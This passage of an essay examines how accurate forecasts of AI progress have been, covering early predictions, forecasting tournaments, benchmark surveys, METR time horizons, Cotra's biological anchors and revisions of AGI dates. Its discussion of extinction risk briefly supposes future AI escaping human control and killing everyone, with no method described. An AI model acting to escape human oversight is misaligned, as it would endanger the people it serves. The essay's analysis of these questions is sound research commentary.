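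Company heads can still be suspected of issuing warnings that serve their business. In January 2026 Amodei published an essay warning that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power", and Quartz observed that it also read as a positioning statement. In September he wrote that companies could use coordinated pacing to make AI safer without giving up "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A company near the front of a race gains if everyone agrees to slow down together. His company, Anthropic, was also preparing to sell shares to the public. It planned to caution investors about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but lawyers try to list every conceivable danger in such documents, so the caution is weak evidence of what its leaders believe.

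The marketing charge fits individual researchers less well. Drake Thomas of Anthropic replied that he would give up all his shares for a 1% higher chance of survival, and that he and his colleagues were simply frightened. Zeteo asked whether they would do so once Anthropic's shares began to trade, which is a fair question because nobody can take Thomas up on his offer. But Coxon did give up his job, and Alex Turner publicly agreed with him after leaving DeepMind in June. The marketing theory also doesn't explain early warnings well. Legg called AI the century's number one risk in 2011, when DeepMind had no product to sell and the opinion was more likely to put off investors than to attract them.

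Employees who give sincere warnings can still be wrong. Someone who has spent years at a company where most colleagues expect superintelligence soon may find the idea more obvious than the evidence justifies, and people who already expect it are more likely to apply to work there. Both effects would make employees' estimates too high. Their shares and salaries have the opposite effect, since it is uncomfortable to believe that one's own well-paid work might kill everyone. Bengio, a professor, suspected that a similar discomfort had kept him from worrying for years.

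## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

The weight to give employees, professors or superforecasters depends partly on how well each group has forecast AI before. Some leading researchers in the 1950s and 1960s greatly overestimated how fast AI would progress. Since 2022, most groups have underestimated it, and superforecasters have often been further off than AI experts.

### Early optimism

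In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. I. J. Good's forecasts for his own idea, an "explosion" set off by a really useful artificial brain, were also too early. In 1959 he guessed that such a brain was 20 years away, give or take a factor of 1.5. In 1962 he chose 1978, and in 1970 he chose 1994, give or take ten years.

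Muehlhauser (2016), who had moved from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, checked the original sources of early AI forecasts. He concluded that hype about AI did peak between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers often exaggerate it. A much-quoted 1970 article in *Life* magazine quotes Marvin Minsky of MIT as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and a researcher who had spent a lot of time with the reporter said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context.

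Muehlhauser also defended Simon, who wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep many jobs, those where machines had the smallest advantage, which is compatible with machines being able to do every job. By 1980 machines could do very little of the work people did, so the forecast was wrong whether or not he meant "any work" literally.

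Donald Michie's 1972 poll of computer scientists is better evidence than any single quotation. Muehlhauser reports that 27% of respondents expected AI at the adult human level within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50 years. More than half were therefore too optimistic, although the most common answer was more than 50 years.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published the best-known study of predictions about human-level AI in 2012, using a database that the Singularity Institute had assembled. Of the 95 predictions that gave a date, over a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Good's three dates were 20, 16 and 24 years away. A date that far off is still close enough to excite people, but few will remember to check it. Armstrong and Sotala also found that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions whose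 dates had already passed.

Many of the 95 predicted dates were still in the future in 2012, so Armstrong and Sotala could show that experts and amateurs gave similar answers but not that they were equally accurate. Such collections also draw heavily on a few small groups. In one that Muehlhauser examined, about 70% of the predictions came from the earliest AI scientists, a close group of futurists from the 1990s, or the people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

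After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. Their caution was justified for decades, but it was a poor basis for predicting AI progress in the 2020s.

### The tournament's first results

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a much better test because participants gave probabilities for precisely defined events. By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of these concerned what AI could do. Three asked how well AI would perform on MATH (a set of problems from school mathematics competitions), MMLU (a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects) and QuALITY (a test of understanding long texts). The fourth asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

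| What happened | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and superforecasters were further off on all four questions. These errors were not independent, because every result depended on language models improving quickly, and anyone who underestimated that would probably miss all four.

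Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the best and worst groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. One likely reason is that specialists expected fast progress in their own field whether or not it came, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50.

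Individual forecasters in both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the rule that extends the trend.

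### Researchers' milestones

The first AI Impacts survey, in 2016, asked researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with what had happened by then and judged their overall record "just right". But the blog Planned Obsolescence concluded that most experts were surprised by how fast language models improved in 2022 and 2023.

The researchers were too cautious about language and too optimistic about some other tasks, and errors in opposite directions cancel out in an overall score. Their median date for AI that could write a good high-school essay was 2026, but ChatGPT could do it in 2022. They had also expected machines to fold laundry and beat people at the video game Angry Birds well before 2023, but Asterisk found that neither had happened.

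### Forecasts for 2025

The best counter-example to the claim that everyone underestimates AI is a survey that the website AI Digest ran between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Its 421 respondents forecast AI's best scores on five benchmarks by the end of 2025 and some of its effects on the wider world. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, helped analyse the results.

| Measure | Figure when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
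|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = an expert's solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
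| Americans naming computers or technological advance as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

In AI Digest's survey, the median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, two others were too low, and one was too high. But the respondents were unusual. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and three-quarters gave it more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Their accuracy doesn't show that AI researchers in general, who expected HLMI much later, also forecast well.

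The FrontierMath forecast was also partly lucky. FrontierMath consists of hundreds of original problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. Halfway through the survey, OpenAI announced a model called o3, which scored about 24%. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that this score already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. Since the median for everyone was 40%, the median among later respondents must have been at least 40%. The earlier forecasts were much too low, and the combined median was accurate partly because the survey stayed open long enough to include the later ones.

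Some of the forecasts were too low partly because the survey gave respondents outdated figures. It listed the best score on Cybench as 35%, but a US government institute had already measured 45%. Its revenue figure was also out of date, and Epoch AI estimates that revenue was about $6.4 billion at the time. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, far below the actual $30.4 billion. The respondents were more excited about AI than almost anyone, yet as a group they underestimated how fast revenue would grow and overestimated how much the public would worry about AI.

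Median forecasts can also look better than the individual forecasts behind them. In *Forecasting AI 2025 Update*, Carlini (2025) asked readers of his website for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. On a question about AI's performance in programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no outcome could have fallen inside more than half of them. Carlini could therefore tell, before anyone knew the answer, that many people were overconfident. He found the same pattern on every question.

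### Mathematics

Few people expected AI to advance in mathematics as fast as it has. A clear test is whether AI can solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. In 2025, the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave AI a 20% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2030. The median for 2040 was 60%, though the Forecasting Research Institute reported that a quarter of the experts gave 30% or less.

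On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman writes that the work reportedly took up to 10,000 AI agents and many millions of dollars of computing (Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that it passed several checkers.

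One event can't refute a forecast of 20%, since one in five events given that probability should happen. But this one came early, within the first fourteen months. An expert who spread the 20% evenly from mid-2025 to the end of 2030 would have given that about a 4% chance, and most people would have given it less, because they expected AI to keep improving.

AI researchers outside the panel were further off. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, cites the delayed 2024 AI Impacts survey, whose results seem to have gone online in September 2026. More than 1,000 researchers answered it, and their median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) admits that he gave this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few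 who foresaw rapid progress in mathematics. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

Forecasts for FrontierMath were also too low. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the experts gave a 50% chance of AI reaching 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030. Todd reports that AI reached 94% by September 2026. However, problems with known answers are easier than research. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), FrontierMath's makers separately posed 49 then-unsolved problems, and by autumn 2026 AI had solved five alone and people working with AI had solved another five, leaving 39 unsolved.

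### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that AI models can reliably complete. It times skilled people on a set of software tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI model, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people needed. The "80% time horizon" is the human completion time at which the curve shows an 80% success rate. For example, if a model completes 95% of the tasks that take people half an hour, 80% of those that take three hours and 50% of those that take fifteen hours, its 80% time horizon is three hours, regardless of how quickly the model works.

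When LEAP's spring 2026 survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5, and the public 3. On 8 May, as the Forecasting Research Institute noted, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In eighteen days, the longest time horizon had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase the median expert expected by the end of the year.

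Todd had predicted six hours by the end of 2026 and thought in October that this was on track. If he is right, the experts' forecast will be little more than half the true figure. LEAP also asked when the horizon would reach eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028, so the superforecasters were no longer the more cautious group on this question.

A three-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can replace a programmer for three hours. *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that the tasks leave out much of what makes real software work messy, such as incomplete information and coordination with others. The forecasters were predicting performance on these tidy tasks, so they were still wrong, but we can infer only a limited amount about the economy from their error.

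### Who came closest?

In October 2026, Todd assessed the accuracy of about 18 months of forecasts by group. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while company heads had mostly been a little too optimistic. According to Todd, assuming that what company heads promised in six months would take six to eighteen months would have worked pretty well as a rule of thumb.

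The forecasts Todd lists mostly support this order. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's figures they had $100 billion by July. Todd forecast that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026. That was well above the average forecast of every group on the panel, but AI had reached 53% a year earlier. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment. His own revenue forecast for the end of 2026, $225 billion for the leading companies, may prove too high.

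Todd blames part of his error on treating exponential growth as linear. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. Someone who expects another two points every six months will forecast 10% after another year and a half. If the score keeps doubling instead, it will reach 32%. Growth must slow as the score approaches 100%, but by then the linear forecast is already far too low. Todd also doubted that the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one.

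He judges some company heads' forecasts generously. In December 2024, Elon Musk said it was increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. In early 2026, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI could complete software tasks with 80% reliability only if they took a human expert about half an hour. Dario Amodei forecast in January 2025 that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, and that period does not end until December 2027. Other public predictions can never be scored because they are too vague. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of public predictions, quotes Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute as saying that humanity had "about a year or two left" to decide whether to replace itself with machines, but nobody could agree on the date when that decision became impossible.

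The scenario *AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, April 2025) is easier to score because it makes many numerical predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on its quantitative measures in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted speed, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%, but slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue. Todd estimated the overall pace at 70–90% of the predicted speed and called the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts.

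Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, though they published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet. The result for METR's time horizon depends on which forecast the grader uses. Progress was 4% faster than in a central run of their forecasting model, but a third slower than on the graph they had originally published, which contained an error. A strict grader would use the graph, because that is what readers saw in 2025.

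By July 2026, AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench, which scores predictions about future events, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. LEAP had asked superforecasters when this would happen. Good Judgment, the company that sells superforecasters' predictions, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the published summary of their answers lacked the nuance of the full report.

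### From benchmarks to extinction

People who expected rapid AI progress have been right more often since 2022, and many of them also fear extinction. A forecast of extinction depends on three judgements: that extremely capable AI will exist, that people will lose control of it, and that it will then kill everyone. Benchmark scores are evidence mainly about the first, so predicting rapid progress correctly is only limited evidence of being right about extinction.

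Suppose Ann and Ben both correctly predicted the FrontierMath scores of 2026. Ann thinks superintelligence would have a 1% chance of causing extinction, and Ben thinks 50%. The scores are not evidence for Ben's opinion over Ann's, because both expected them. If the scores lead both to raise their probability of superintelligence by 2050 from 60% to 90%, Ann's estimate of the overall extinction risk rises from 0.6% to 0.9%, and Ben's rises from 30% to 45%, which is still fifty times Ann's.

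In the little data available, short-run forecasting accuracy has little or no relation to people's long-run views about AI. In the 2022 tournament, it was unrelated to beliefs about existential risk. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast the 2025 benchmarks about as well as those who expected it later. If short-run accuracy can't help settle when human-level AI will come, it is unlikely to help settle whether that AI will kill everyone.

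Revenue is even weaker evidence about the risk of extinction. It shows that customers find AI useful, and they would find it useful whether or not a later system tried to escape human control. But revenue also funds the development of more capable systems, so it is relevant to how soon the danger might arise.

The absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't refute the warnings. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance by 2100, spread evenly over the years, expects about a 0.13% chance in any one year, and someone who gives it a 1% chance expects about 0.013%. Both think a year without extinction is almost certain, so such a year is little evidence about which of them is right. A few more years without extinction would count more strongly against a forecast that puts most of the risk before 2030.

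The superforecasters' errors weaken one argument for low estimates of the risk. Part of their optimism in 2022 came from doubting that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive soon. They gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm its existence by 2030, compared with 9% from the experts, and that question is still open. If AGI does arrive by then, superforecasters who relied on having plenty of time will have to raise their estimates, though those who thought people would keep control of it could leave theirs unchanged.

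## How do forecasters revise their dates?

Forecasters who have been wrong about benchmarks or revenue must decide how much to change their other forecasts, including their dates for AGI. Probability theory has a rule for this. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance that AI progress over the next few years will be fast. They think a certain hard benchmark will fall this year with probability 0.8 if progress is fast and 0.2 if it is slow. The overall chance that it falls is:

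0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.2 = 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.38

If AI solves the benchmark within the year, the forecaster should raise the chance of fast progress from 30% to 0.24 ÷ 0.38, or 63%. If it doesn't, the forecaster should lower the chance to 0.06 ÷ 0.62, or about 10%.

Before the year begins, the forecaster has a 38% chance of moving to 63% and a 62% chance of moving to 10%. The weighted average of those two results is 30%, which is where they started. This is true of any evidence, so a person who expects, on average, to give fast progress a higher chance next year should already give it a higher chance today. They may still know which direction is more likely. In this example, a fall is more likely than a rise, but the rise would be larger (33 points compared with 20), which offsets its lower probability.

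### What a run of revisions shows

Several well-known forecasters have moved their AGI dates earlier many times in a row. This does not necessarily mean they failed to learn, because a careful forecaster will also revise repeatedly in the same direction when the possibility they thought less likely turns out to be true. If AI systems pass two more benchmarks with the same odds, and the results are independent, the forecaster above goes from 63% to 87% and then to 96% without making a mistake at any step.

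How often forecasters' probabilities climb from low to high can reveal whether they revise too slowly. Someone who starts at 30% and revises correctly will reach 90% at some point on no more than a third of their questions, because 30 is a third of 90. If they reach 90% on eight out of ten unrelated questions, they must be starting too low or reacting too little to evidence. Questions about AI are related, however, since benchmark scores, revenue and AGI dates all depend on the same models improving. A single run of revisions in one direction therefore shows that the evidence repeatedly differed from the forecaster's expectations in the same way, but not whether the cause was bias or bad luck.

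### Dates that recede by themselves

The rule about averages applies to probabilities. A date with a 50% chance behaves differently, because it can move later simply because time passes.

Suppose a forecaster in January 2026 thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the ten years from 2026 to 2035. Their 50% date is the end of 2030. If 2026 passes without AGI, nine equally likely years remain, and the 50% date becomes the middle of 2031. The forecaster could have predicted this half-year slip with 90% confidence. They were still consistent, because there was also a 10% chance that AGI would arrive in 2026, more than four years before their 50% date.

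The slip can be larger. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in each year that begins without it will always put the 50% date about six and a half years away, so the date moves a full year later with every year that passes without AGI. This repeated postponement is logically consistent, though critics laugh at it, but such a forecast is also very hard to refute.

Moving a forecast later can also make a forecaster less certain. AI Futures Project told a reader that a year of new data should make its forecasts more precise on average. But if AGI starts to look further away, the remaining probability spreads over more years, partly because computing power and the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly further in the future.

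### The same people, asked twice

A group's average can move without anyone changing their mind. If 100 people give AGI dates that average 2045, and 50 newcomers give dates that average 2035, the group's average falls to about 2042. The 13-year shift between the AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023 may partly reflect a change in who responded, because each survey had a new sample.

LEAP's question about how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040 avoids the problem, because the same panelists answered it in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026. They used a ten-level scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised. Credit cards are at level 7 on this scale (a "technology of the decade"), electricity is at level 8 (the century), agriculture is at level 9 (the millennium), and the rise of humans is at level 10. Forecasting Research Institute gives these averages for the 264 experts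 and superforecasters who answered both times, and for the public:

| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters moved their forecasts about twice as far as experts did and closed roughly half of the gap between the two groups. The larger revision was sensible because they had underestimated AI progress by more than the experts had. The level they most often chose as likeliest also changed, from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". The share of experts who chose "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%.

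Even so, 74% of the experts and superforecasters stayed within one point of their first answer, and some of the others lowered theirs, although AI had mostly beaten expectations in the nine months between the two surveys. Some of these changes are probably noise, since few people would spread their probability across the levels in exactly the same way twice. Still, the result is good evidence that experts' opinions really changed between 2025 and 2026, and that most changed only a little.

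### Cotra's biological anchors

Some forecasters publish the model behind their date, which makes it possible to see what they got wrong. The best-known model of the early 2020s came from Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy. Cotra (2020) tried to estimate when somebody could afford to train "transformative" AI, which at the time she pictured as AI able to do almost everything that remote workers do, scientific research above all. Leaving out many details, the method had four steps:

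1. Estimate how much computation the human brain does, and imagine a neural network that does as much. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives the result as about 10¹⁵ adjustable numbers, compared with about 10¹¹ in GPT-3.
2. Estimate how many calculations it would take to train that network. The answer was about 10³⁰ multiplied by the "horizon", the number of seconds the network must act before it finds out how well it did. The horizon is about a second for playing a slot machine and might be ten years for starting a company.
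3. Estimate how fast the supply of computation is growing, through higher spending, cheaper chips and better algorithms, which get the same result from fewer calculations.
4. Find the year in which the supply meets the requirement.

Nobody knew the right horizon, or whether the brain was the right comparison, so Cotra took a weighted average of several "anchors". One was the total number of calculations done by all animal brains throughout evolution. The result was a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2050.

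In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander used John Crox's analysis of Epoch AI's data to find the error in Cotra's forecast. Her estimates of spending and chip prices were close, and she largely foresaw the boom in data centres. But she expected better algorithms to make computation 30% more productive each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Together with some smaller errors in the same direction, this meant the "effective" supply of computation grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she had forecast.

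In a simplified calculation, changing the assumed growth rate of computing moves the forecast by about ten years. GPT-3 took about 10²³ calculations to train. With a horizon of about a day, transformative AI would take about 10³⁵, a trillion times as many. If the computing available for training grew 3.6-fold a year from 2020, it would reach that level in about 2042. At 10.7-fold growth, it would do so in about 2032. Crox put Epoch's numbers into Tom Davidson's later version of the model and got 2030 as the date for AGI.

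Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one paper. "Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, the image-recognition network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, had halved every 16 months through 2019. Cotra lengthened the halving time to about two and a half years because she thought algorithms would improve faster on a narrow, well-defined task than on AI in general. Instead, they have improved faster on the hardest problems, where more improvements were still to be found. Even 16 months would have been too long, since a 200% annual gain means halving the requirement in less than eight months.

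Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on this component of the model's four main ones, but the model gave it a single value with no range. In 2022, the forecaster Marius Hobbhahn criticised this and argued that it made the model overconfident. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect. A realistic range for the most doubtful input would have spread the dates out more and made the later correction less surprising.

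*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes this diagnosis, arguing that the hard part is estimating how much computation AGI needs and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. She may have, but that error would have affected the date less. At the growth rate she assumed, needing a tenth of the computation brings AGI forward by less than two years, so only an error of more than a billionfold would bring it forward by twenty.

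In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, published in August 2022, Cotra (2022) moved her 50% date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Her most important reason was that she now required less of AI for it to count as transformative. She thought that AI able to automate most AI research would transform the world almost as quickly as AI able to automate science in general, so part of the ten-year shift came from a change in what she was forecasting. She also found that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had estimated, and she noted that AI had passed some benchmarks sooner than forecasters expected.

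Cotra revised her forecast in the right direction, but none of her main reasons directly corrected the estimate of algorithmic progress, which was the largest error. A reader asked about that estimate in the comments, pointing out that more recent data suggested efficiency was doubling every year.

In January 2026, a post on Planned Obsolescence, a blog where Cotra writes, gave a 10% chance of nearly full automation of AI research by the end of the year and a 5% chance of AI that outperforms top human experts. Within two months, she wrote in another post there, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), that her software forecasts for the year were much too conservative. She had also predicted that AI would not get a mathematics paper into a top journal that year. In a third post, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she wrote that she had thought this prediction was wrong too, but on checking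 found the evidence more ambiguous than she had assumed.

### The authors of *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* with others, have kept an unusually full record of their dates. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives most of the dates below. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

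| When | Kokotajlo's 50% date | Lifland's 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | No record |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | No record |
| November 2020 | 2030 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

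Kokotajlo's earliest dates are rough. The first two are inferred from probabilities he entered on Metaculus, and in November 2020 he was forecasting a "point of no return" rather than AGI. His apparent 20-year jump during 2020 may therefore partly reflect a change in what he was forecasting.

In the second half of 2025, both men moved their dates later. Kokotajlo said events were moving somewhat more slowly than in *AI 2027*. Lifland cited corrections to their earlier forecasting model, evidence of "downlift" (AI tools slowing programmers down), and then the first results from a new model, which they published in December. The passage of time can't explain much of this, since Kokotajlo's date moved by about two and a half years in nine months.

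The Guardian and other newspapers made the change look larger by comparing the year in which *AI 2027* was set with output from the new model. The scenario was set in the year its authors thought most likely, which is usually earlier than the 50% date. If 2027 has a 20% chance and each later year has a little less, 2027 is the most likely year, but AGI will probably arrive after it. Some newspapers also treated Lifland's settings in the new model as Kokotajlo's opinion.

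By April 2026 both men had moved their dates earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) focuses on the "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's 50% date for this went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main changes to the inputs were:

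- METR published a new version of its time-horizon measurements, which showed a faster trend, and new models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic stayed on that trend.
- The two men had estimated that the time horizon doubled every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo changed this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5.
- Kokotajlo had thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years. He lowered this to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

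A rough calculation separates the effects of Kokotajlo's two changes. If a working year has 2,000 hours, going from mid-April's longest 80% time horizon of 1.5 hours to three years takes 12 doublings, or 66 months at the old speed. At the new speed it takes 48 months, and reaching only one year takes 42. So three-quarters of the difference comes from the faster trend, which rests on measurements, and a quarter comes from Kokotajlo's judgement of a single model. (The dates in the full model are earlier than these because it allows growth to accelerate.)

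By August 2026, AI Futures Project had moved its dates slightly earlier again and added two methods that don't depend on time horizons. One uses AI companies' revenue. The other uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up the companies' programmers. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, expected the part above 1 to double every five months, and thought an Automated Coder would need an uplift of 20. The part above 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date in the spring of 2028. He was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date, and became more confident. But the project acknowledged that its forecasters might have subconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing opinions.

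It also clarified that its dates now assume AI development goes as fast as technically possible. The earlier forecasts were vague about this, though some of the forecasters already assumed it. Dates from different points in 2026 may therefore not be directly comparable, and the assumption matters more now that companies are discussing a deliberate slowdown.

### Other forecasters moved at the same times

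FutureSearch compared AGI forecasts from well-known individuals who had given dates at least twice, and found three phases. Between 2023 and early 2025, most moved their dates earlier, although Tamay Besiroglu, who has worked on AI forecasting at Epoch, was an exception. During 2025, Dario Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community moved their dates later, as did Kokotajlo and Lifland, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised a date moved it earlier, including the comparison's writer.

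FutureSearch's comparison is useful because it follows the same individuals, except for the Metaculus community, whose membership changes. But the forecasters used different definitions of AGI, and some changed their definition between forecasts. FutureSearch also rounded the forecasts to four points in time. Counting only people who revised leaves out those who looked at the same evidence in early 2026 and saw no reason to publish a new date. The comparison is therefore good evidence of the direction of the moves but not of their size.

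### Did new evidence drive the changes?

In 2025, forecasters moved their dates further into the future in response to evidence about reasoning models and GPT-5. Much of the excitement early that year was about reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, more than two-thirds of their improvement came from giving them more time to think. This looked like a gain that companies could make only once, because there weren't enough chips to keep increasing thinking time at that speed. GPT-5 came out in August, and Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), took it as some evidence that OpenAI saw little benefit in larger pretraining runs. At the rate of improvement he assumed, AI would need another four years to do month-long tasks with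 80% reliability.

Part of the case for later dates has since weakened. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, cites a later analysis by Redwood Research, which found that even as AI models took on much longer tasks, they still cost only about 3% as much as people doing the same work. Wiblin had relied on the argument about thinking time in January, but partly withdrew it in July in response to the better data.

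Wiblin also sorted the evidence of 2026 by whether it had surprised him. He counted five reasons to expect AGI sooner, including that useful AI agents had arrived about a year earlier than he would have guessed and that revenue had grown faster than almost anyone had expected. His one reason to expect it later was that AI was still bad at messy practical work. For example, an AI model managing a café in Stockholm ordered 120 eggs although the café had no way to cook them. On balance, he moved his date about one year earlier.

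Kokotajlo and Lifland changed their forecasts in response to METR's time-horizon trend. Wiblin did not, because he had already expected time horizons to double every four months, while they had expected 5.5. All three responded correctly, since evidence should change a forecast only if it differs from what the forecaster expected. Wiblin considered a mathematical result from May ambiguous and was a little surprised that AI had not achieved more in mathematics. He said this in July, before the announcements about the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, so he might weigh the evidence from mathematics differently now.

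New evidence explains the 2026 revisions well, just as the sudden success of machine perception explains why some researchers changed their minds after 2012. It explains the 2025 revisions less well. Most of these forecasters moved their dates later that year, but Epoch AI's broadest index of AI capabilities shows no slowdown then. Progress on the index sped up two- to threefold in late 2024 and has continued at that pace.

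### Do forecasters overreact to new models?

Opinions about AI can change much more than AI itself does. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought it would take another decade to make them work. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he compared them to a powerful "alien tool" that somebody had handed out. Wiblin notes that the public saw GPT-5 as a massive flop, even though it was exactly on the existing trend.

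A single model release should usually change a forecast very little. Suppose an impressive model has a 50% chance of appearing this season if progress is fast and a 40% chance if progress is slow. Its appearance should raise a 30% chance of fast progress to only 35%. Three such models in a row would raise it from 30% to 46%, if each were independent of the others.

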